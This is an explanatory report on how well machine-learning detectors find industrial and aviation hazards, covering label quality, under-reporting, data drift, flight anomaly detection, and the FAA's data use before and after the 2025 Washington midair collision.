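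The team then asked 20 people who worked with safety equipment to mark the failure modes in the same 25 notifications about shutdown valves. Average agreement was 41%, ranging from 13% to 68% across notifications. These figures overstate the disagreement, because some participants chose the same failure mode but highlighted different words. Participants also interpreted the same text differently, taking "alarm on closing time" to mean that a valve had not fully closed, had closed too slowly, or had closed when it should have stayed open. A model trained on one specialist's labels would learn that person's interpretations, and some of its answers would count as errors if tested against a colleague's labels.

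In its audits, Havtil has found critical shortcomings in companies' equipment labelling, classification and maintenance history. It also reports that companies move some repairs into other categories, such as projects or modifications, so the real maintenance backlog is probably larger than their indicators show. If a detector used the size of the backlog to judge risk, a site could lower its risk score by reclassifying overdue work.

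### How under-reporting misleads a model

It is hard to measure how many incidents go unreported, but a later study for Havtil gives some indirect evidence. In *A Study of Maintenance as a Cause to Incidents*, Metcalfe, Røed and colleagues (2025) reread 17 public investigations of serious incidents in the Norwegian petroleum industry. Ten of the investigations had concluded that maintenance contributed, but the team thought it had contributed in all 17. If a model's labels came from the original conclusions, seven of the 17 (41%) would be wrong by the team's standard.

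That figure depends on the team's judgement and on a broad definition of maintenance, which includes setting goals, planning and analysis as well as repairs. Even so, serious incidents receive far more scrutiny than near misses, so records of smaller events are unlikely to be more complete.

The same study collected information from eight operators and found large gaps in what they record. Samarbeid for Sikkerhet's *Statistics and analysis of HSE incidents and data* (2025), an industry recommendation, counts a hazardous situation that could have caused harm as an incident. But Metcalfe and colleagues found that most of the companies entered only incidents and near misses in their incident databases. They recorded dangerous conditions less often, or not at all, when the equipment was not part of a safety barrier. All eight kept maintenance and incident records in separate software, with little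 information passing between them. A detector trained only on the incident database might therefore have no data on a sluggish valve that technicians had dealt with as routine maintenance.

Six of the eight companies said that inadequate maintenance contributed to dangerous situations only to a small or very small extent. The study suggests that they may have been thinking only of mistakes during repairs, or that they lacked the records to see the connection. A model trained on those records would also miss the connection.

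Reporting that is equally poor everywhere does less damage than uneven reporting. The number of reports a model sees is:

recorded events = true events × share reported

Suppose the plant's day crew has 40 near misses a year and reports 80% of them, while the night crew has 100 and reports 20%. The database then contains 32 near misses from the day crew and 20 from the night crew. A model trained on it would rate the day crew as 1.6 times as risky, although the night crew really has 2.5 times as many near misses. If both crews had reported half, the database would contain 20 and 50, and the model would underestimate both risks but rank the crews correctly.

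Testing the model on records kept out of training would not expose the error, because those records come from the same two crews. The model could predict future reports very accurately and still send inspectors to the wrong shift. If managers then persuaded the night crew to report 60% of its near misses, its count would rise from 20 to 60, and the model's estimate of its risk would triple even though only the reporting had improved. If managers punished the crew for its higher score, the crew would soon report fewer near misses again.

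Engineers can look for uneven reporting by comparing reports with a source that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose instruments record 50 slow valve closures, technicians report 30, and 15 events appear in both sources. If the two sources are independent, the technicians' share of the instrument-recorded events estimates their share of all events:

15 / 50 = 30 / *N*, so *N* = 100

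The technicians would then have reported about 30% of slow closures, and the two sources together would have missed 35 of them. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the two sources are independent. If an instrument alarm prompts technicians to write a report, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of *N* too low. The method also needs instruments that can register the event, so it is more useful for valve faults than for misunderstood instructions at shift handover.

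### Drift: when good records go out of date

A detector can also fail because conditions have changed since its training data were collected. Suppose the plant fits new actuators that close a healthy valve in 12 seconds instead of 8. The detector has learned that slow valves tend to fail, so it flags nearly every valve with a new actuator. Staff would probably notice the false alarms within days.

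A change of feedstock could be harder to spot, because familiar readings can carry a different risk. If a new ethylene supply leaves more deposits in the valves, one that closes in nine seconds may be much more likely to stick than a nine-second valve was last year. A new reporting rule can change the labels without any physical change, for example if the plant starts to count any closure over 13 seconds as a failure. The wording of written reports can also change. Participants in the workshop that Ottermo and colleagues ran said that newly trained technicians may use different words and abbreviations from those of 10 to 20 years ago.

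One common test for drift compares recent inputs with the training data. Engineers sort the values into bands and calculate a population stability index, where *p* is a band's share of the training data and *q* its share of recent data:

index = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q* / *p*)

Suppose 70% of closing times in the training data were under 10 seconds, 25% were between 10 and 15, and 5% were longer. In the latest quarter the shares are 50%, 35% and 15%. The index is 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.21. A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that values below 0.1 indicate stability and values above 0.25 indicate a major change, so 0.21 would justify a closer look. The index does not show whether the valves have deteriorated or the plant has bought different ones. It would also miss the feedstock problem while closing times stayed the same.

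To detect that kind of drift, engineers have to compare the detector's scores with what later happened to the valves, but few valves fail. If the recall of the valve classifier described earlier fell from 75% to 60%, it would catch about 12 of the next 20 failing valves instead of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The operator might need several years of failures to be sure that recall had fallen.

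Hazardous plants usually keep a formal record of changes to equipment, materials and procedures. An operator can require a review of the detector after each relevant change, which is safer than waiting for statistical tests to show a problem. Engineers may then need to collect new data before they rely on the detector's scores again. These reviews will miss changes that nobody thought to record, such as a new habit among technicians, so the statistical tests are still useful.

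### How successful repairs distort the labels

Acting on a detector's warnings also changes the data it will later learn from. Suppose the plant's detector raises 100 alarms in a year, and 60 concern real faults. Crews repair 50 of the faulty valves before they fail, but the other ten fail first. If the plant's database counts only failures, it will omit the 50 faults that crews found and repaired.

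| What happened after the alarm | Number | Judged by inspection | Judged by failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew found a fault and repaired it | 50 | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Faulty valve failed before repair | 10 | Correct alarm | Correct alarm |
| Valve had no fault | 40 | False alarm | False alarm |
| **Precision** | **100** | **60%** | **10%** |

A manager who saw the 10% figure might reasonably switch the detector off. If the crews had ignored every alarm and all 60 faulty valves had failed, the same database would have shown a precision of 60%, so the detector's recorded precision is highest when nobody acts on its warnings.

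Retraining on these labels builds the error into the model. Suppose a share *q* of a group of valves with similar readings is labelled "failed". If the model gives them all the same score, the average of the training penalty described earlier is smallest when that score equals *q*. If the 100 alarms came from such a group, training on the inspection results would push the score towards 0.6, while training on failures alone would push it towards 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on failures alone would raise no alarms for these valves. Their readings would still be a warning sign, but few of the valves would be labelled "failed" because crews had responded to the earlier alarms and prevented failures.

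The next year, another 60 valves with the same readings would develop faults, and without alarms all of them might fail. Those failures would enter the database and eventually raise the score again. The detector can therefore recover, but in this example only after 50 failures that crews would otherwise have prevented.

### What better records cost

The most direct remedy is to record what each inspection found before anyone cleans, adjusts or repairs the equipment. The label can then be "faulty" or "not faulty", whether or not the valve would eventually have failed. Technicians should also record how they discovered the fault because, as Ottermo and colleagues point out, this determines whether a dangerous failure was revealed at once or stayed hidden until a test or an emergency. They propose five categories for the method of discovery in place of the eleven in the international standard,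 and would remove "other" and "unknown" from the lists. Shorter lists should help, but removing "unknown" could lead technicians to guess. A category such as "not yet known", which someone has to update after the repair, would avoid this.

Classifying old records takes a lot of labour. Ottermo and colleagues estimate that four to six people need three or four days to classify 500 notifications, and that nearly 30,000 notifications took about four labour-years. At seven and a half hours a day, the first estimate works out to 11 to 22 minutes of labour per record. Classifying the 100 alarms in the example would therefore take 18 to 36 hours a year, which is worthwhile if it keeps a useful detector working. Classifying a backlog of several decades is harder to justify, especially since the work can't recover what a technician saw but did not write down.

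Inspecting only the valves that trigger alarms doesn't reveal the faults the detector missed. Regular tests of shutdown valves can reveal them, because those tests cover valves with and without alarms. For equipment without such tests, the operator would have to inspect a random sample of the items that did not trigger an alarm. In the earlier example, five of the 970 valves with no alarm were bad, so technicians would need to inspect about 194 of them, on average, for each missed fault they found.

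Those inspections can add risk if technicians have to open or disturb the equipment. Metcalfe and colleagues cite research by Vinnem and Røed, who linked almost 60% of leaks on the Norwegian continental shelf to manual intervention. An operator should therefore get as much information as possible from tests that crews already carry out, and reserve extra inspections for equipment where a missed fault would be more dangerous than the inspection.

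## Can these tools find hazards that people have missed?

Airlines have better operational data than most hazardous industries because onboard recorders measure every flight in the same way, whether or not anyone reports a problem. This makes aviation the best place to see whether a detector can find hazards that people have missed.

*Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) used records of over a million flights from one airline. Each record held about 300 sensor readings, control inputs and weather measurements per second, so a two-hour flight would produce about two million values. Airlines usually search such data with exceedance rules, which flag any flight that breaks a preset limit, such as a limit on speed or rate of descent. Anyone can check these rules, but they find only the problems that someone anticipated.

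### How anomaly detection works on flight data

NASA's Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection (MKAD) was an early attempt to go further. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two flights are. According to NASA's *MKAD (Open Sourced Code)*, the algorithm uses one kernel for the sequence of switch settings and another for continuous readings such as speed. In its simplest form, the combination is a weighted average, with η between 0 and 1:

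*K*(**x**, **y**) = η *K*ₛwitches(**x**, **y**) + (1 − η) *K*ᵣeadings(**x**, **y**)

One way to compare two switch sequences is to find the longest series of actions that both contain in the same order. If that series has *L* actions and the full sequences have *m* and *n*, the similarity is *L* / √(*mn*). Suppose one crew sets partial flaps, lowers the landing gear, sets full flaps and arms the spoilers, while another lowers the gear first and does the rest in the same order. The longest shared series has three actions, so the similarity is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. A rule that flags speeds or heights outside set limits would not detect this difference.

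MKAD then learns a boundary around a set of normal flights. Training gives a weight α to the flights near the edge of the set and chooses a cut-off ρ. The score of a new flight is:

*f*(**x**) = Σ αᵢ *K*(**x**ᵢ, **x**) − ρ

A negative score means the flight lies outside the boundary, and the software flags it. Engineers also choose roughly what share of the training flights may fall outside. If they choose 1% and train on 20,000 flights, the software will treat up to 200 of them as anomalous even if all 20,000 were safe. The number of anomalies is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an airline's flights are.

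Another method, clustering, groups similar flights and flags those that fit no group. *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that updates its groups as data from new flights arrive. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a flight's data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the data from them. After training mostly on ordinary flights, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, so the error serves as an anomaly score, much as in the plant detector described earlier. An analyst can see which readings had the largest errors, but not why the network produced different values.

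### Which unusual flights matter?

The 2016 study compared three methods, including MKAD, on 20,000 unlabelled flights. It covered only the part of each flight below 10,000 feet, where most accidents happen, and specialists checked the findings among the 100 most anomalous flights from each method. One method's top 100 included 11 flights with unusual switch changes and two that strayed from the glide slope, the correct descent path to the runway. Another's included 15 with unusual switch changes. The specialists confirmed that these oddities were real, but an odd switch sequence is not always a hazard. Nobody knew which of the 20,000 flights were dangerous, so there was no way to calculate how many the methods had missed.

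These tools can raise many irrelevant alarms. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (2020) applied a neural network to the flight tracks of aircraft arriving at Las Vegas in January 2018. The network classed 9.5% of the tracks as anomalous, or about 1,900 of the roughly 20,000 arrivals in a month. Helicopters made up 42% of the anomalies. They fly very differently from airliners, so a model trained mainly on airliners may flag them even when they are flying normally. The software could process five years of tracks in less than five hours, but an analyst who spent five minutes on each anomaly would need about 158 hours to review a single month's anomalies.

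The researchers therefore grouped the anomalies by aircraft weight and then classified them as "notable" or "non-notable". The notable group included faulty data as well as risky flying, so a notable anomaly was not necessarily a hazard.

A classifier trained on expert feedback can do some of this sorting. In active learning, specialists mark a small batch of flagged flights as relevant or irrelevant, and engineers train the classifier on those labels. The software then selects the flights whose scores are closest to 0.5 for specialists to mark next, because those labels will improve the classifier most. Suppose 190 of the 1,900 Las Vegas anomalies are relevant, and the classifier removes 1,500 anomalies, including ten relevant ones. Precision rises from 10% to 45%, and analysts still see 180 of the 190. Specialists can also give a reason for rejecting a track, such as "helicopter on its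 usual route", so that the software can discard similar tracks at once.

The danger is that the classifier also learns what the specialists consider normal. It will then hide hazards they no longer see as hazards, which can include a helicopter on its usual route.

A readable model makes such assumptions easier to spot. *From the reconceptualisation of the safety event to an innovative systemic risk management approach* (Toti, 2024) reviewed research on unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or with its flaps set too late. Most of the studies used a single database and produced patterns that people could not interpret. Toti's own model produced rules instead. One rule predicts an unstabilised approach when a flight left late and is making up time, flies too fast between 5,000 and 3,000 feet, and sets its landing flaps late, below 1,000 feet, with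 at least one of these deviations severe. Aviation specialists judged the rules useful and easy to understand. A reader can also see a weakness in this rule. Setting the flaps late is close to the definition of an unstabilised approach, so the link with late departures is more interesting.

### What the data showed before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways.

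In March 2025 the NTSB reported 944,179 take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In the same period, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those encounters, or about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB counted encounters by the distance between aircraft, whether or not an alert sounded, although Fox News described the 15,214 encounters as planes receiving alerts.

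Other official figures were very different. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) explains that the first estimates from the industry's shared safety-data programme conflicted with later ones, and that the NTSB set up a group to document the data. The table shows the main measures, with details from Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

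| Source | What it counts | Period | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 1.5 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance system | Instructions to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | 15 |
| FAA risk tool (ARIA) | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 390 |
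| FAA radar analysis (PDARS) | Airplane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on either of two routes | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 65.6 |
| FAA radar analysis (PDARS) | The same, within 500 feet | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 5.6 |

These figures could all be correct because they count different things, but each has gaps. Voluntary reports depend on someone deciding to write one. The radar averages match the counts of 4,067 and 348 encounters only if the data cover 62 months, but the stated period lasts 86, so some months are probably missing.

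The cockpit system, TCAS, has a more serious gap. It first warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, issues instructions to climb or descend. It does not give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, to avoid needless manoeuvres near the ground. The Washington aircraft collided at 278 feet, and a detector trained on TCAS instructions would have had almost no data on encounters at that height.

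### The events that reviewers dismissed

The FAA also had a tool for automatically identifying risky events, called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA). Broderick reported in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that ARIA had found no near-midair collisions among more than 800 reviewable incidents in the Washington area over three years. That result makes ARIA's recall seem very poor.

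Homendy's testimony gives a different explanation, that the software raised the events and people dismissed them. ARIA generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA staff who reviewed them classified none as a near-midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and mostly concerned with whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers did not normally look for pilots' reports of the same event, and an FAA manager acknowledged that reviewers could disagree about whether a collision had been possible. At the average rate in the radar data, about 200 encounters within 500 feet would have occurred over 36 months on the two helicopter routes alone.

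Machine learning could have made this worse. A classifier trained on the reviewers' decisions would have learned to score such events close to zero, and a test set labelled by the same staff would not have exposed the error.

Access to the data was also poor. Before the accident, the FAA had not used its radar analysis to track close encounters. The shared safety-data programme could obtain ARIA's distances but did not actively monitor them, and the airline, PSA, had no access to them. The Army did not take part in the programme, and helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were triggering alerts in airliners.

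Some people did know about the hazard. Staff at the airport's control tower appear to have used incident reports to identify several hotspots, including one at the site of the collision, and to propose changes to the helicopter chart. The FAA's air traffic organisation resisted their efforts. A contractor who checked whether the tower followed the rules also raised concerns about conflicts with the helicopter routes.

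In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's failure to review available data regularly and to act on recommendations. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford accepted much of this criticism, telling senators in *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident* that the problem had been "a failure to translate that data into action".

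### Would a distance rule have been enough?

For the Washington hazard, a rule could have been very simple. If *d* is the horizontal distance between an airplane and a helicopter and *h* is the difference in height, software would record an encounter when:

*d* < 1 nautical mile and |*h*| < 400 feet

The count of 15,214 is based on this rule. After the accident, the NTSB used radar data to map encounters on the two helicopter routes and found clusters in several places, including the accident site. Engineers could have found the hazard without traffic data. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, flying over the river's eastern shoreline, would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach. FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter charts, which could have revealed this, but the agency could not produce any record of those reviews for Washington.

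This argument relies on hindsight. The map showed several clusters, and someone would still have had to decide which were dangerous. Distance also doesn't measure whether aircraft are converging. Two aircraft 900 feet apart and moving away from each other may be safer than two that are 2,000 feet apart and closing at 120 knots, which could collide in about ten seconds. But engineers can correct for this by dividing the distance by the closing speed, which also requires no machine learning.

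False alarms from simple rules are a bigger problem when controllers have to respond in real time. Homendy cites research estimating that 81–87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive are nuisance alerts. In the half hour before the Washington collision, such alerts were audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. A monthly count is easier to use because an analyst can look at how many encounters there were and where, without having to respond to each one within seconds.

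The FAA lacked an agreed definition of "too close" and someone responsible for acting when the count was high. In recommendation A-26-37, the NTSB asked the FAA to create an objective definition of a close-proximity encounter and a public database of where such encounters happen. Airlines, the Army and outside researchers could then compare airports and check whether the numbers were rising. In A-26-38, the NTSB asked the FAA to notify those involved in a close call while the relevant data still exist. In May 2026 the FAA said it had addressed several of the NTSB's recommendations and was evaluating how to address the others, but it did not mention the database.

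A common definition would also give machine-learning developers consistent labels. A model might then find combinations of traffic, weather and procedures that make some encounters more dangerous than others at the same distance. In Washington, however, better pattern recognition would have made little difference unless the people who could move the helicopter route had acted on the results.

### The search for similar airports

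The FAA began looking for similar hazards elsewhere in February 2025. Its acting head, Chris Rocheleau, told a congressional hearing the next month that an AI-led review would be finished within a couple of weeks (Fortune, 2025). According to the FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025), the agency used machine learning and language models to scan incident reports and other data for signs of risk.

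People had already narrowed the search to airports with charted helicopter routes and nearby airplane traffic, and to offshore helicopter operations in the Gulf. Much of the analysis also seems to have been conventional. Homendy's testimony describes an FAA study of helicopter routes that used radar data, TCAS alerts and reports of near-midair collisions to count encounters by distance and time to contact. The study left out Washington. The FAA told the NTSB in January 2026 that it had since analysed helicopter traffic there in depth, but the NTSB had not received that analysis when it completed its report.

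At Las Vegas, the first site to cause concern, the FAA found that its agreements required helicopter operators to avoid airplane corridors but did not define the corridors' height or width. Controllers were also not warning returning tour helicopters and airplanes about each other, so flights routinely failed to meet the required separation. The FAA has not said which of these findings came from a model. Both findings concerned the FAA's own agreements and working practices, so local staff must have known at least some of the facts, even if nobody had recognised the risk. The concentration of helicopters was also known, as the study of the airport's 2018 flight tracks shows.

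Controllers began directing the helicopters more closely and giving pilots more warnings. Three weeks later, the FAA reported 30% fewer "proximity events", meaning encounters with a raised risk of collision even if everyone had followed the rules. *Plane collision alerts drop 30% at Las Vegas airport* (Funk and Golden, 2025) calls these events collision alerts, which are not quite the same. It quotes Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, who thought such a quick drop indicated that a real hazard had existed.

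Guzzetti's conclusion is plausible, but the FAA gave only the percentage. Suppose there were *a* events in the three weeks before the change and *b* in the three weeks after. If events happen independently and nothing else changes, a rough test of whether the drop could be chance is:

*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*)

A *z* below about 2 could easily be due to chance. A fall from 10 events to 7 gives 0.7, while a fall from 100 to 70 gives 2.3. Even a large *z* would not rule out other causes, such as fewer helicopter tours. If the new procedures did cause the drop, it shows that closer control works, but it is not evidence that a model was needed to discover the problem.

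The FAA looked at Van Nuys and Hollywood Burbank, two Los Angeles-area airports less than ten miles apart with closely spaced approach and departure paths. This geography was obvious from any map. In a 2025 trial, the agency lowered the circuit that aircraft fly around Van Nuys by 200 feet to keep them further from planes landing at Burbank. The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* attributes the change to the agency's review of airports with mixed traffic. The FAA made the change permanent in January 2026 after "preliminary data" indicated fewer TCAS alerts for planes arriving at Burbank, but it did not say how many fewer.

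Two months later, a helicopter crossed the final approach at Burbank and had to turn away from an arriving airplane. The FAA had been examining traffic around the airport for almost a year, so the close call shows that a site under review can still have an uncorrected hazard. It doesn't show that the FAA's change at Van Nuys had failed, because that change addressed a different conflict.

The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & Federal Aviation Administration Announce New Measure* (2026) cites that event and a similar one at San Antonio in February. The FAA suspended visual separation between airplanes and helicopters near busy airports, so controllers there can no longer rely on pilots to see and avoid each other. The announcement attributes the decision to a year-long review with "innovative tools". Bedford told senators that AI-enabled analysis had revealed a structural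 reliance on visual separation. The NTSB had warned about the limits of "see and avoid" well before the Washington collision, so the weakness was not new. The FAA's analysis may still have helped by showing how widespread the practice was, which would justify a national rule instead of a change at one airport.

### Did Foundry prompt the San Francisco ban?

FOD News attributed the ban on side-by-side landings at San Francisco to Palantir's Foundry platform. If that is correct, the ban would be a clearer case of software leading directly to a safety measure. The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026) described the same Politico report more vaguely, saying that the program had identified "unspecified safety issues".

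The FAA did not mention Foundry in its statements when it introduced the ban. A spokesman told Thurber (*FAA Prohibiting Side-by-side Approaches at KSFO*, 2026) that the measure came from a regular quarterly quality-assurance review and was unrelated to the risk assessments that followed the Washington collision. The agency also told Aviation Week (2026) that the change resulted from a routine review, but declined to give details. A source with knowledge of the decision said that no specific incidents had prompted it. The later reports also give a slightly wrong date. The ban took effect on 31 March, and Bloomberg Government's *FAA Warns of San Francisco Airport Delays, Adds Safety Rule* (2026) covered it that day.

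Both accounts could be partly true. Quality-assurance staff might have used Foundry in their quarterly review, and the anonymous source might not have counted TCAS alerts as incidents. But the FAA's on-record explanation was a routine review, so Foundry's part in the decision is unconfirmed. FOD News therefore overstates the evidence when it calls this a publicly confirmed case of AI analysis triggering a change at a major American airport.

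The hazard was already well known. San Francisco's two arrival runways are only 750 feet apart, and for decades pilots had landed on them side by side in clear weather while keeping each other in sight. If Foundry did contribute, it may have shown that crews or controllers were applying the procedure wrongly, which would be useful new information about the hazard.

The disruption from the ban is easier to establish than its safety benefit. The airport's maximum arrival rate fell from 54 planes an hour to 36, though runway works that began at the same time caused half of that reduction. Smits (2026), in *FAA Eases, But Doesn't Lift, SFO's Parallel Landing Restrictions*, reports that about 41% of flights were at least 15 minutes late during the restriction. On 12 August the FAA introduced a staggered approach that recovered some of the lost capacity but kept the ban on side-by-side visual landings.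 None of these reports gives the number of TCAS alerts before and after the ban, so they don't show how much safer the airport became.

Foundry's main contribution may be to bring records together. An unnamed FAA official told Politico that the data had always been there but in separate systems. The platform combines radar, aircraft positions and incident databases, and human analysts check what it flags. Combining records could be very valuable, as the scattered data on Washington suggest, but it doesn't require machine learning. *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (Pawlyk, 2026) describes the more ambitious aim of predicting potential problems with take-offs and landings.

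### How often do the searches miss hazards or raise false alarms?

The FAA's public statements about its searches describe hazards that it found and corrected. They do not give the number of sites the software flagged, the number of flagged sites that analysts rejected, or the number of hazards the software missed that were later found another way. Without these figures, nobody outside the agency can calculate the tools' precision or recall.

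The software may have missed the helicopter crossings behind the close calls at San Antonio and Burbank, or it may have flagged them beforehand and the FAA was slow to respond. The agency has not said which. According to The Independent, Foundry could not have prevented the LaGuardia collision, because it looks for recurring patterns and does not predict single events with several causes. FOD News reports that the FAA now uses Foundry to find other airports whose vehicles lack transponders. That is sensible, although a complete list of vehicles and their equipment would give the same answer.

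Homendy called a live demonstration of Foundry impressive but said its effectiveness depends on how analysts set its parameters. A wide definition of "too close" would flag many sites that need no action, while a narrow one could miss the site of the next accident like the one in Washington.

*A Survey of Flight Anomaly Detection Methods* concludes that individual methods of detecting anomalies in flight data miss certain significant ones. Using several methods together may catch more of them, but gives specialists more flights to review.

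The FAA could test its own tools on the Washington case by giving them only the data available at the end of 2024 and having them rank the country's airports by the risk of a collision between an airplane and a helicopter. Analysts would then check how high Washington ranked and how many of the airports above it had a hazard that needed correcting. They would also have to make sure nobody tuned the tools using knowledge of the accident. One collision is too few to estimate recall, but the agency could compare the result with a ranking based only on the number of encounters within 500 feet. If that simple count ranked Washington just as high with no more false alarms, the tools would have added nothing in this case.

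## Can they tell whether a safety barrier still works?

Most safety barriers stand idle until something goes wrong, so they can fail without anyone noticing. If a shutdown valve sticks the day after its annual test, the plant may run for almost a year without it. Suppose valves fail at a constant rate of λ per year and technicians test them every τ years. The chance that a given valve is out of action at a random moment is roughly:

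unavailability ≈ λτ / 2

If valves fail once per 50 valve-years and are tested yearly, the average probability that a valve will not work when needed is 1%. This average covers the whole group, so it does not distinguish a healthy valve from a sluggish one. A detector adds useful information only if it can identify the worse valves before their next test.

### From indicators to a failure estimate

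Engineers usually start with indicators, which are numbers that an operator updates at regular intervals to track something that affects risk. Common examples are sensor faults, overdue maintenance and hours of training. Norway's petroleum safety regulator has required indicators of the technical performance of barriers since 1999, according to Paltrinieri's chapter in the volume edited by Le Coze and Antonsen.

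One of the chapter's examples is a floating drilling rig that uses computer-controlled thrusters instead of anchors to stay above its well. A pipe called a riser connects the rig to the wellhead on the seabed. If the thrusters push the rig away from the well, the riser tilts, which can damage the wellhead or the valves that seal the well. The same drift tilts the riser more in shallow water. A drift of 20 metres tilts a straight riser by about 3.8 degrees in 300 metres of water, but only 0.8 degrees in 1,500 metres.

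Several barriers stand between a drive-off and a damaged wellhead. Alarms prompt an operator to stop the thrusters and to disconnect the riser by hand. If the manual disconnection fails, an automatic one should follow when the rig reaches its final position limit. Paltrinieri gives six examples of indicators for these barriers, most of them covering the previous three months:

- failures of the thruster controls
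- failures of the sensors that monitor the thrusters
- hours the operator spent in a simulator
- cases of inadequate communication involving the operator
- delays in shift changes
- share of the time with more than one operator on watch

The usual way to combine such indicators is to give each one a score *s* from 0 (good) to 1 (bad) and a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. A simple version then places the barrier's failure probability between a best and a worst case:

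*p* = *p*_best + (*p*_worst − *p*_best) × Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

Suppose that simulator hours for the manual disconnection score 0.8 with a weight of 0.5, communication scores 0.2 with a weight of 0.3, and shift delays score 0.5 with a weight of 0.2. The weighted score is 0.56. If the failure probability can range from 1% to 20%, this score puts it at about 12%. To get the frequency of wellhead damage, engineers multiply the frequency of drive-offs by the failure probability of each barrier. Suppose there are 0.02 drive-offs a year, the operator fails to stop the thrusters 30% of the time, and the automatic disconnection fails 5% of the time. Combined with the 12% for manual disconnection, this gives one damaged wellhead in about 29,000 years. These numbers are invented, but real ones would have the same problems. The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently, although the same tired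 operator may be responsible for two of them. The weights also need a justification, and Paltrinieri cites criticism that these models have a tangled structure and no clear method for choosing weights.

### Thirty years of simulated drive-offs

A machine-learning model can derive the weights from examples. Paltrinieri reports a test in which the same two kinds of model as in the MHIDAS experiment had to recognise an increase in the frequency of wellhead damage. The linear model had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.80, and the neural network had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.84. Both did far better than the models used to recognise deadly releases.

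However, the examples came from a simulation of the indicators over 30 years. The simulation drew on the "bathtub curve" for the technical indicators and on expert judgement for the others. The curve describes equipment that fails often when new, rarely in mid-life and often again as it wears out. Nobody observed 30 years of drive-offs, so the answers that the models learned to reproduce must also have come from calculation or judgement.

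As with the simulated tank fires described earlier, high recall shows only that the models reproduced the simulation. If the experts assumed that operators with little simulator practice disconnect too late, a model trained on their data will link little practice to late disconnection, whether or not that link exists on a real rig. A real rig can also have a fault that no indicator covers, such as an error in the positioning software.

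Wellhead damage is too rare to test the model's estimates directly, but engineers could check the steps that lead to it, such as a failed disconnection. If 50 rigs each practised disconnection four times a year and 12% of the attempts failed, there would be 24 failures a year to compare with the model's estimates. The valve classifier described earlier can be checked in a similar way, because a proof test shows whether each valve closed in time. A model of barrier failure is much more believable if it correctly predicts the results of such tests.

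### Nuisance alarms at an ammonia plant

Paltrinieri's other barrier example uses real data from a section of an ammonia plant that Tamascelli and colleagues studied. The alarm system recorded 26,473 alarms in just over four months. More than 96% of them came in a single month, and ten of the 194 alarm sources produced more than 80%. Those ten sources averaged over 2,100 alarms each, compared with fewer than 30 for the others.

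Many were probably chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly within a short time. This can happen when small fluctuations keep carrying a temperature across its alarm limit. Chattering weakens a barrier because an alarm protects the plant only if someone notices it and responds. The team trained models to predict which alarms would chatter. The linear model had an accuracy of 0.95 and precision and recall of 0.94, and the neural network was one percentage point lower on each.

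Predicting which alarms will chatter is much easier than predicting barrier failure. The alarm log contains thousands of examples and shows within minutes whether an alarm chattered, whereas a failed shutdown valve may stay hidden for months, and the next one may fail for a different reason. Alarm sources that chatter also tend to do so again, so a rule that simply picked the ten noisiest might have done well too. Paltrinieri compares the two models with each other but not with such a rule.

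The concentration of alarms in one month raises another doubt. If the team split the records at random, alarms recorded seconds apart in the same episode could have ended up in both the training and the test data. The models would then have been tested partly on near-copies of their training examples. A test on data from a later month would be more convincing.

Engineers can often stop an alarm from chattering by setting it to clear only once the reading has moved well away from the limit. This may be a better remedy than even a good prediction.

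### Finding faults in process data

A detector can also look for signs of failure in the plant's temperatures, pressures and flows. This works best for barriers that are always active, such as reactor cooling. A shutdown valve that stands open has almost no effect on the process, so it can be stuck without changing any readings.

Most research on this kind of detection uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 computer simulation of a large chemical plant. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) wrote that it had been a standard test for anomaly detection for nearly three decades. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport*, a 2025 paper that uses a newer version, lists 28 faults and several operating modes, and notes that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another.

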